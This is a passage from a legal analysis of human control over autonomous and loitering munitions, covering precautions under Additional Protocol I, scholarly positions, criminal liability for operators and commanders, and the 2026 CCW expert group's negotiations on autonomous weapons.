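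Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in his own name, gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, after several attacks on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles and cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner notes that the doubts should have come before the first attack. In the other case, a pilot who had released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. The duty can therefore continue after launch, as long as someone can still change the outcome.

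Proportionality is harder for an operator to judge from a single screen. Some commentators argue that a tank driver or pilot in a large operation cannot weigh the military advantage of the whole attack and has to trust the planners. Quéguiner agrees that the advantage depends on the whole operation, but argues that the driver may not ignore what is in front of him. If fleeing civilians take shelter under a bridge he has orders to destroy, he must at least suspend the attack to let them leave, or ask whether the order still stands.

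An operator who sees workers beside a real launcher is in the same position but has less time. Asking a commander could easily take longer than an 8-second dive. If the weapon needs approval to attack, the operator can ask while it circles, but an operator who has only a veto must break off the attack first and ask afterwards. The duty is therefore much easier to meet if the munition can climb after a wave-off and try again.

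The detailed duties in Article 57 cover attacks that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This looser wording applies to a warship that fires at an aircraft over open water, as the Vincennes did, although Quéguiner considers the customary rules more detailed.

### States outside the Protocol

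The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Protocol I, but customary law still binds them. Customary law develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of an ICRC study first published in 2005, lists constant care and all feasible precautions as customary duties. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats the whole of Article 57(2) as customary law.

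At a 2021 roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL), a speaker connected with the Israeli military, giving a personal view, accepted that customary law requires certain precautions but said that states disagree about their scope and wording.

Rule 19 of the ICRC study requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, whereas Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol simply requires it to cancel or suspend. The difference hardly matters if jamming blocks the abort command, because the operator then cannot stop the attack. It could matter if an abort would work but bring a military disadvantage, such as revealing the launch crew's position. A commander might then argue under the customary wording that stopping was not feasible, but the Protocol's wording does not allow that argument once the target is plainly civilian.

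### What "feasible" demands

When Britain signed the Protocol, it understood "feasible" to mean what was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. Critics feared that this would let armies put military interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations to its definition when it ratified, and the CCW's revised protocol on mines contains a similar definition. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Algeria declared that anyone assessing a military decision must consider the circumstances, means and information available when it was made. An inquiry therefore has to judge the munition's operator by what the screen showed at the time, not by evidence gathered afterwards.

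An army doesn't have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but Quéguiner argues that it must consistently use the most effective means reasonably available and look for more information if it is in doubt. An attack on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. In the earlier example with 2 launchers and 500 other trucks, only about one alert in four was correct, so a careful commander could not conclude from an alert alone that a truck was a military target. If the munition can zoom in, someone has to use the close-up or check another way.

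Quéguiner accepts faster checks on targets that appear suddenly, but says the procedure must still allow real precautions. According to a Human Rights Watch report he cites, American estimates of civilian harm in the 2003 Iraq war generally worked well for targets planned in advance but much less well for sudden ones, because there was too little time.

The army partly determines how much time an operator has. An operator may be able to do very little in eight seconds, but the army could have announced the attack earlier, assigned fewer munitions to each operator or required approval. Whether a precaution was feasible therefore depends on what the whole organization could have done, as well as the person at the screen. By that test, the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's recommendations are much harder to defend than the Patriot crew's one-minute decision.

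The duty also requires effort rather than a particular result. Quéguiner quotes the lawyer William Fenrick's summary that "persons acting in good faith may make mistakes". A committee that reviewed the 1999 NATO campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal said that a few failures don't prove a precaution inadequate if it works in a very high percentage of cases.

That reasoning could excuse many errors by a weapon with a good average record. Quéguiner limits it by arguing that each incident still needs its own review, and that repeated failures oblige an army to change its precautions. If operators miss four wrong attacks in ten in exercises, the army must make changes before it can again treat the veto as an adequate precaution.

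### When something "becomes apparent"

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. Suppose the munition's picture shows the mast clearly but the operator is looking at another screen. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel has not arisen because nothing has become apparent to the operator, so an army could avoid the duty by overloading its operators.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care, which applies throughout an operation. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen quotes, interprets "constant" as requiring situational awareness at all times, not only during preparation. If the same holds for a loitering munition, an operator who receives a picture from it must make reasonable efforts to watch it, and the army must make that possible. This conclusion is plausible, but the manual's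 experts were writing about computer networks, and neither they nor Article 57 set a minimum level of attention.

The operator also does not need to be certain before aborting. In Quéguiner's example, an aircrew sent to destroy a command centre finds that the building displays a protective emblem, such as a red cross. The crew must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. If no confirmation comes, they may not attack. A veto system reverses this rule in practice, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is still unsure when time runs out. An operator with real doubts about the truck should therefore abort, and an army breaks the rule if it teaches operators to veto only when they are sure.

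A weapon's own sensors may also detect the problem. Jensen argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on outside evidence or evidence it has gathered itself. If the munition's camera picks up several people near the launcher, software that records them but cannot stop the dive would fail this requirement, even if the operator saw nothing.

### A weapon that nobody can stop

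The duty to cancel an attack seems to have little meaning for a weapon that cannot be aborted. On one view, the duty does not apply after launch, and Jensen takes this view of missiles and field guns. Armies have long fired shells and unguided rockets that they could not call back, and few lawyers think that every such shot violates Article 57.

For a loitering munition, the duty to cancel then depends on when the attack begins. If it begins with the dive, the duty lasts throughout a three-hour search, whereas nobody has that duty during the search if the attack begins at take-off. A munition that does not respond to any commands would prevent its users from carrying out the duty. Treating the dive as the start of the attack fits the purpose of the rule better, because there is no particular target whose status could become apparent until the munition selects a truck.

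In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that although the state owes civilians a duty of care, its agents can no longer influence events once they have released a weapon that chooses its own targets. They worry most about loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified the launch may soon change.

The comparison with shells is weak because a shell lands much sooner after it is fired. In the earlier farmyard example, the chance that someone arrives is 78% during a three-hour search, but it would be about 0.4% during a shell's 30-second flight. A gunner cannot call back the shell either, but the information behind the shot has little time to go out of date.

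Even if using a weapon without an abort does not violate 57(2)(b), choosing it may violate 57(2)(a)(ii), the duty to take precautions when selecting weapons. Quéguiner concludes that states have no duty to buy precision weapons but must use those they own when this is practically possible and would reduce civilian harm. By the same reasoning, an army with two otherwise similar munitions would generally have to use the one with a working abort over farmland. An army that has only munitions without an abort may still use them, but only where the limits set before launch make an unexpected change after launch very unlikely.

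A third possibility is a weapon whose abort function stops working when the enemy jams the link. The legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, whom Jensen quotes, argue that the duty of constant care requires designers to keep an autonomous aircraft from crashing into civilian objects when its link fails. If the duty covers where a drone falls, it should also cover whether a munition keeps attacking, so deciding what a weapon does when it loses its link is partly a legal decision.

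### Verification before or after activation

In response to these problems, the ICRC holds that whoever activates the weapon must first judge the legality of every strike it could make, and that people cannot delegate this judgment to a machine. It also wants a new treaty to require effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, which suggests that it does not think the advance judgment is enough.

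Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can complete the duty of verification when the weapon is activated. Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, applying the law to it, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. The last part is impossible until the weapon has found something.

Before the farmland mission, a commander can study reconnaissance pictures, read the test results and establish that a rocket launcher is a military objective, but cannot verify a truck that nobody has seen yet. Assessing whether the civilian harm would be excessive also requires knowing what the target is, so the proportionality judgment has to remain partly open.

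If Sari is right, verification has to be finished after launch. A supervisor can do this with enough time and good enough information. Without a supervisor, either the software does it, which the ICRC considers unlawful, or the duty is not met. The ICRC could reply that strict enough limits ensure in advance that every possible target is lawful. That is feasible in a patch of sea that contains only enemy warships, but over farmland the commander would have to predict the movements of everyone who lives there.

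### What legal scholars require

The disagreement over Article 57 reflects a wider one about whether human control is a legal requirement in itself or only a way to meet the existing rules.

Amoroso and Tamburrini go furthest. Under the rules described earlier, they would accept a veto only for defensive systems and would require human approval even where there are no civilians, because they believe that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity. They would apply this approval requirement to the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry on the edge of the demilitarized zone.

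They recognize that their scheme needs a new treaty, and Amoroso and Tamburrini sketch one in their ICRAC report. It would have separate sections on training, on design and on use, along with duties of transparency and verification. Designers would have to give operators information they can understand and an account of why the weapon proposes an attack. (The experiments described earlier suggest that an explanation alone would not help operators catch wrong targets.)

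Existing international humanitarian law (IHL) has no rule on how much a person must intervene in an autonomous attack. But IHL places its duties on people, so McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022) that those people must keep the practical ability to fulfil them. They need enough information about the attack and enough power over the weapon to respond when circumstances change.

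McFarland recognizes that the law already tolerates missiles nobody can guide and mines nobody watches, so he treats intervention as a form of risk management. The more likely a weapon is to behave unlawfully without help, the more able a person must be to intervene. He pays particular attention to "runaway failure" and to software that meets a situation its designers did not foresee. His approach fits the evidence well because it ties the required ability to abort to the place and the weapon. But McFarland's summary gives no threshold, so two armies could reach opposite conclusions about the same 5% error rate.

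In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that the phrase is vague and even finds the vagueness useful, because states can agree on a broad principle first and give it content through practice, as they have with the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. But she wants distinction, proportionality and precautions to serve as a minimum, so that no definition of control may increase the danger to civilians or soldiers.

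Crootof therefore rejects ICRAC's demand that every attack allow a rapid abort. A precision-guided munition may be safer for both sides than a bomber with a crew, even though the crew could turn back. This example is evidence against a universal rule, but weaker evidence against a narrower rule for weapons that search for their own targets, because the munition flies to a target that someone has already chosen.

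In an earlier article, Crootof called a weapon "effectively autonomous" if its operator lacks the time to assess the target, its military significance and the likely side effects. By that test, many weapons are effectively autonomous even though their operators can veto an attack.

Other American scholars object to a separate standard. *Out of the Loop* (2013), by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, responded to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Crootof quotes, argue that meaningful human control is in some respects "quite at odds with the fundamental structure" of the law of armed conflict. With Daniel Reisner, they wrote that what matters is ever greater compliance with that law's core obligations.

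Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human brain to carry it out. In his view, the test should be the best possible application of the law rather than the best a human could manage. He cites the Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who similarly regards the law's focus on human judgment as a product of history.

Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a serious difficulty for Jensen's own view. Legal terms such as "excessive" are vague partly so that people can use judgment and later defend it, but software learns from precise labels, which may not exist for such terms. Jensen replies that this is a limit of technology, not of law, and that no state may field a weapon that cannot apply the rules. His position is therefore more permissive about future weapons than about present ones. A munition that matches shapes cannot assess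 whether the harm to a farm family would be excessive, so a person still has to make that judgment.

Writers elsewhere in Asia have taken intermediate positions. Jensen reports that Qiang Li and Dan Xie, writing from a Chinese perspective, want stricter design standards as autonomy increases and encourage states to adopt a new convention on AI weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published in an Indian defence journal, argues that existing law is sufficient for some systems, that fully autonomous ones need new rules, and that a blanket ban would be premature.

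Applied to the farmland case, the main positions lead to roughly these results:

| Scholar | Munition with a veto | Munition that nobody can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| McFarland | Acceptable if the operator has enough information and power | Acceptable only if the risk is low enough without help |
| Sari | The operator can complete the verification | Part of the verification falls to the software |
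| Crootof | Acceptable if the attack meets the existing rules | The same |
| Jensen | Acceptable if the attack meets the existing rules | The software must be able to call off the attack itself |

None of them would accept a nominal veto as proof that an attack is lawful. They disagree about an unsupervised weapon that performs at least as well as people do. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would still be wrong, while Jensen sees no legal objection.

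### When failing to veto is a crime

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime. Quéguiner distinguishes a negligent failure to take precautions, for which the state is responsible, from individual criminal guilt. Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, criminalizes intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

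An operator who fails to veto the attack on the drilling rig is harder to prosecute than one who approves it, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. A prosecutor might argue that launching and watching the munition were parts of one attack, but this argument is harder to make if somebody else launched it. Protocol I helps a little, because Article 86 obliges states to act against breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, and Article 57(2)(b) creates such a duty.

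To convict the operator, a court would generally need proof that the operator had a duty to stop the attack, could still have stopped it, and knew what would happen otherwise. The likely results vary widely:

| What the operator did | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Recognized the rig and let the attack continue | The clearest case for a war crime |
| Suspected a rig and deliberately did not zoom in | Possibly a war crime, depending on the court |
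| Was busy with another munition | Usually no war crime, but perhaps neglect of duty under military law |
| Honestly believed the label "launcher" | No war crime, because of the mistake |
| Recognized the rig after the last abort point | No crime, because it was too late |

The second case depends on whether recklessness is enough. In 2003, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of General Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter because it requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

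Automation bias makes the fourth case the most common. An operator who trusts a wrong label makes an honest mistake, and the better the weapon's record, the more reasonable that trust seems. A veto system's log is blank whether the operator believed the label or recognized the rig and did not intervene. To tell the two apart, an army would have to record what was on the screen and perhaps where the operator was looking.

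Quéguiner reads Article 57(2)(b) as meaning that no instruction issued before an attack is final, so a soldier cannot escape responsibility simply by citing an order. An operator who recognizes that the target is a school bus still has a duty to abort, even if a commander has ordered the operator to veto nothing.

### What the commander must have known

A commander can be guilty either for deciding to use the weapon or for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime.

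The decision to launch may involve more guilty knowledge than anything the operator does. In the unrestricted farmland mission, the munitions examine 500 other trucks and wrongly match 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is over 99%. An operator who sees one doubtful truck can believe it is a launcher, but a commander who has read the test results and expects the munitions to attack every match unchecked knows that they will almost certainly destroy a truck that isn't a launcher, even without knowing which one.

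With that knowledge, the commander could hardly call the result an unforeseeable mistake. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the attack was indiscriminate or that the commander knew the expected harm was clearly excessive compared with the value of destroying the launchers.

Command responsibility, the second route, covers crimes by people under the commander's effective control. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. Protocol I has a similar rule for superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that such crimes were happening or about to happen.

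This rule fits autonomous weapons badly because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator honestly believed the label, the operator committed no crime either, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The rule does apply if, for example, the commander does nothing after learning that an operator is knowingly letting attacks on civilian vehicles go ahead.

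Crootof therefore doubts Human Rights Watch's claim that meaningful human control would close the accountability gap. An informed, well-trained operator may deploy a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody expected. The army can identify who was in control, but without wilful wrongdoing it cannot convict that person of a war crime.

Jensen sees no such gap. He thinks responsibility under Article 57 extends from whoever fires the weapon to local and strategic commanders and to the people who develop, review and approve it. He is right that many people have duties, but this does not mean that any of them had the state of mind a war crime requires.

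### The operator as scapegoat

The opposite danger is that the nearest person takes the blame for a system they could not control. In a 2016 paper that Crootof cites, M. C. Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organization behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Crootof similarly describes a poorly trained person who presses a button whenever a light comes on as a rubber stamp and probably "a legal and moral scapegoat".

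The worry that junior soldiers will bear responsibility that belongs to their superiors predates autonomous weapons. During the negotiations on Protocol I in the 1970s, Switzerland objected that the words "those who plan or decide" might have this effect, and several other delegations agreed. In its official commentary, the ICRC replied that most delegations wanted to cover junior officers in close combat too, but concluded that the high command must train them well enough to act correctly. By that standard, an army that taught Patriot crews to trust the system shares responsibility for what the crews did.

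The second Patriot shootdown fits Elish's description closely, because the Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director after an attack that began with a false missile track. The official report on the Vincennes, which focused on Captain Rogers, is another example.

Criminal law already protects the operators Elish is concerned about from conviction, because an honest mistake is not a war crime. They can still be reprimanded, lose their careers or be publicly blamed, all of which require much less proof. The protection also has a drawback for victims, because when a misled operator is acquitted, there may be nobody else who is guilty.

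It would be better to match responsibility to each person's power over the attack, so that naming a supervisor does not relieve anyone else. Quéguiner's account of the chain of decision holds the intelligence service responsible if its unreliable information causes the error, and the decision-maker responsible for a negligent choice based on good information. For a supervised weapon, the developer would answer for hiding that the weapon was known to confuse rigs with launchers, the commander for assigning ten munitions to one operator, and the operator for ignoring a mast that was plainly visible in time to abort.

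Laura Dickinson, whose work Jensen summarizes, recommends administrative procedures such as inquiries, sanctions and organizational reforms. These procedures don't require proof of criminal intent, and they can lead to corrections to a display or a training course as well as discipline for a person. Their weakness is that the army usually investigates itself.

Crootof proposes "war torts", an international system of liability that would deter serious violations, improve recognition of state fault and compensate victims. At present, victims can rely on little. In 1996, for example, eight years after it shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without accepting legal liability.

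## What governments have agreed and where they differ

Governments disagree as much as lawyers do about whether anyone must be able to stop an autonomous weapon once it is operating. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, the GGE adopted by consensus a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing a "set of elements" for a possible future agreement on autonomous weapons. The report is not a treaty, and the group had to write it without prejudging whether one would follow.

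The UN's transcripts of the talks are machine-generated and not official records, so quotations from speakers may be slightly wrong. One transcript gives "control and human judgment" as "controlling human judgment", which means something quite different.

### The draft of December 2025

The group worked from a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. (LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It listed five measures that states should take:

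- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- effects that the users can anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

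The words "and/or" make the fourth measure much weaker than a duty to provide an abort. A munition that nobody could recall would comply if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran out, even if it had already attacked several trucks. Deactivating a weapon may also come too late to stop an attack that has begun. The draft did not define "timely".

Under other parts of the draft, states were to give operators understandable interfaces and training, and to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Ukraine later wanted to change "should" to "must" in the provisions on bias, arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already requires.

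### "Control and human judgment"

By the summer of 2026, the main sentence required simply "human judgment and control". Belgium pointed out that this was already a compromise for the many delegations that had started from "meaningful human control". In the final week, the Chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment".

The change moves the word "human" away from "control". Pakistan had explained the difference between judgment and control in 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. Judgment covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Control is the ability to act on those judgments, which includes stopping an attack already under way.

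The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes a debate on 1 September about reordering the phrase "human judgment and control". Pakistan warned that the new order could suggest that a machine might control itself. Israel supported the change because the original phrase, read as a single concept, could imply that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human control is only part of the controls an army needs, although human judgment remains essential.

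Pakistan's worry was plausible. In the same debate, Finland said an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack at any point. An automatic abort helps only when the software itself detects the problem.

The new word order prevailed. A week later, the Chair presented the adopted report and described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, along with measures for exercising them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) paraphrases the requirement as "human control and judgment". This wording again applies "human" to control, which some delegations had worked to avoid.

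### Which weapons the report covers

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". They must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

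Hours before the adoption, the Chair put on record how the group understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function.

On that reading, a munition that attacks unless its operator vetoes the attack is an autonomous weapon, because it can attack without intervention, while one that cannot dive without approval is not. A weapon with both modes, such as Patriot, would count as autonomous even while its crew was using the mode that requires approval. A drone that Directive 3000.09 treats as semi-autonomous in one unit and as a supervised autonomous weapon in another would be autonomous in both under the Geneva text.

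A bill in the US Senate, S. 4697, also defines autonomous weapons to include supervised ones, so a weapon can meet the definition even if its operator has a veto.

The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which helps define what paragraph 25 covers. It means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still autonomous. The directive makes nearly the same distinction, and neither text resolves the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

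Sari sees a different problem with the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair thought the new wording meant the same. Sari doubts this, because modern networks can link sensors, software and weapons in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of a weapon just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack, and might need a legal review as a weapon.

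### Must people keep the ability to act?

In 2025 the Chair asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. The alternative he offered, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

By September 2026, even strong supporters of human control mostly accepted that it need not be constant and direct. Sri Lanka, an exception, called indirect control a legal loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision, although it was willing to look for a compromise. The main argument had narrowed to whether people must at least keep the ability to act on their judgment while the weapon operates.

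The Chair's proposal of 1 September allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL. Ireland wanted to add that a person must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" and keep that capacity "throughout the operation of the system".

Norway objected that, under the Chair's wording, a decision made before activation would always be enough. It thought such a decision would sometimes be enough, but not always, because Article 57 requires constant care as circumstances change. Norway therefore proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgments, including when changed circumstances require a reassessment. It added that this would not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at a particular moment, someone must be able to make the weapon follow that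 judgment at that moment.

Pakistan supported the Irish and Norwegian proposals. It argued that the words "provided they determine" could let a forecast substitute for control. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

Israel objected to the same words as too strict, because they might require a person to make a legal determination for every use of the weapon. It said IHL contains no such requirement. It wanted the text to specify the lawful result and leave states free to reach it through design, planning and settings chosen before use. It also opposed any wording that implied continuous supervision.

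Singapore thought the Irish wording implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Finland said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It proposed deleting "throughout the operation of the system" if the group adopted the Irish text.

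Singapore and Finland are right about individual attacks, but an air defence system can operate for days, even though each engagement takes seconds. Between engagements, the crew can put the launchers on standby, change the area they defend or switch the system off. Ireland's wording could have covered those actions without requiring anyone to review every shot.

Norway's version fits the evidence better because it ties the capacity to act to moments when the law requires a new judgment. Such moments are likely during a munition's three-hour search but rare during a shell's 30-second flight.

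Nobody can apply a new judgment to a munition that keeps searching after it loses its link. Norway's wording would therefore support a rule requiring the munition to stop searching when the link is lost, at least where circumstances are likely to change.

The ICRC took a position between these. It said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In an isolated stretch of sea, limits on time, area and targets might give people control over its effects without a live operator.

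The ICRC also considered all the measures in the Chair's list, including timely deactivation, necessary for every autonomous weapon, although its position sounds more permissive than Norway's. It pointed out that users had to be able to deactivate the weapon but did not have to do so every time. Canada, Israel and the United States did not accept the whole list as requirements for every weapon. The practical disagreement is therefore as much about whether the measures are compulsory as about the phrase "human control".

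### The United States, Britain, China and Russia

The United States rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States argued that international humanitarian law already requires human judgment where it matters and that a fixed standard could hamper operations against enemies who face no such limit. The amount of judgment would depend on the weapon and setting, so a defensive system against drones might need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city.

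Pakistan replied in September that care is a standard of conduct and differs from capacity, which is an ability to act. A diligent operator is still exercising care even if the abort command cannot reach the weapon. The American phrase describes how people should behave but does not guarantee them any power over the weapon.

The American proposals in September were more specific. The delegation said three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It proposed two others "to the extent feasible". One was to deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose, wording adapted from the CCW's protocol on mines. The other was to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene.

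The last proposal describes an abort more clearly than the December draft did, because it covers an individual engagement as well as the weapon as a whole. But the United States wanted to remove the words "in a timely manner" from the deactivation measure, arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits for operating a weapon. The word "feasible" leaves open whether an army that chose a munition without a radio link could later argue that aborting was not feasible.

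Britain wanted the text to connect the law, the people who must obey it and the measures of control they use to do so. People judge what the law requires and use these measures to act on that judgment. The measures may apply to the weapon, its surroundings or the people using it. Britain warned against focusing on one moment in a weapon's life. It thus recognized the value of limits set before launch, but its approach does not by itself determine when an operator must also be able to intervene.

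In a 2022 working paper, China listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, the impossibility of terminating them, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to evolve beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons, it said, would always remain under human control, and people could suspend them at any time.

If an unacceptable weapon must have all five characteristics, the category is very narrow and would exclude a munition with a working off-switch, even if nobody watched its attacks. But an acceptable weapon must be one that can be suspended at any time, which excludes a munition that is out of radio range. Many real weapons seem to fit neither description.

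China's proposals in September were looser than that description of acceptable weapons. China supported human control as a core element and preferred to keep the word "human" next to "control", but agreed that control need not be constant. It wanted states to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. It also opposed listing limits on scale, duration and area, and preferred to keep only limits on target types, because armies can satisfy the law in different ways in different battles.

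Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL but said states should choose its forms and methods. A government could accept that principle and still give the operator no means of stopping an attack.

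### What negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The final text still requires control and human judgment and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law, but it is less specific than the drafts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
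| Law that people must ensure compliance with | International law, particularly IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Use prohibited | Separate prohibition removed |
| Number of engagements | One of the suggested limits | Removed |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States to refrain from making or acquiring them | Provision removed |
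| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |

The change in the second row may matter less than Human Rights Watch suggests. Human Rights Watch describes it as a narrowing to IHL alone, but the Chair's wording is broader than that. During the talks, Norway understood a similar American proposal to include human rights law wherever it applies in armed conflict.

The prohibition in the third row matters more for an operator. 한겨레21 reports that the United States considered it redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Israel objected to its substance, arguing that IHL requires reasonable efforts to estimate the expected harm but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

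The American and Israeli arguments are hard to reconcile. If governments disagree about whether users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, a provision that requires this is not redundant. If the provision is removed, indiscriminate attacks remain unlawful, but commanders have no agreed test for a munition whose behaviour they cannot predict.

The text no longer mentions the number of engagements, although Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore it. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but wanted concrete guidance and proposed that a weapon should need new authorization after a set number of engagements. Armies can still impose a cap on engagements, but the practical case for naming the number explicitly is strong, because a cap was the only limit that reduced the worst possible outcome in the farmland example.

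Negotiators also removed requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability that were added to the text in 2026. Russia, India and Israel said some of the terms were unclear. Britain and Australia had suggested qualifying them with words such as "sufficiently" or "adequately", so that nobody could read them as requiring perfect prediction. The University of Nottingham's delegation offered definitions, including one of traceability as the ability to record and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

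An inquiry could learn more from such records than from a blank veto log. According to the Chair's summary, the adopted report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is less specific than a duty to keep records.

It is less clear whether the rule on changing a mission was deleted. 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions, but hours before the adoption Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. Negotiators may have cut the rule at the last moment or kept a weaker version.

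Two further limits that the ICRC wanted are missing. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary use. A weapon that still treats the bus as a target could strike it after it has regained its protection. Excluding such targets before launch would prevent this mistake without relying on an operator to notice the change.

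### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the set of elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then, 76 states supported negotiations on a legally binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%). Under the consensus rule, however, a single objection can block a decision.

Austria wanted the conference to start negotiations, warning that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General also called for negotiations on a binding instrument. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

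In November the conference agreed on a mandate for 2027 and 2028 but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding. So governments that want a binding duty to keep an abort option available still have to persuade those that consider existing law sufficient, and any party can withhold its consent.

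## Turkish legal scholarship and Türkiye's position

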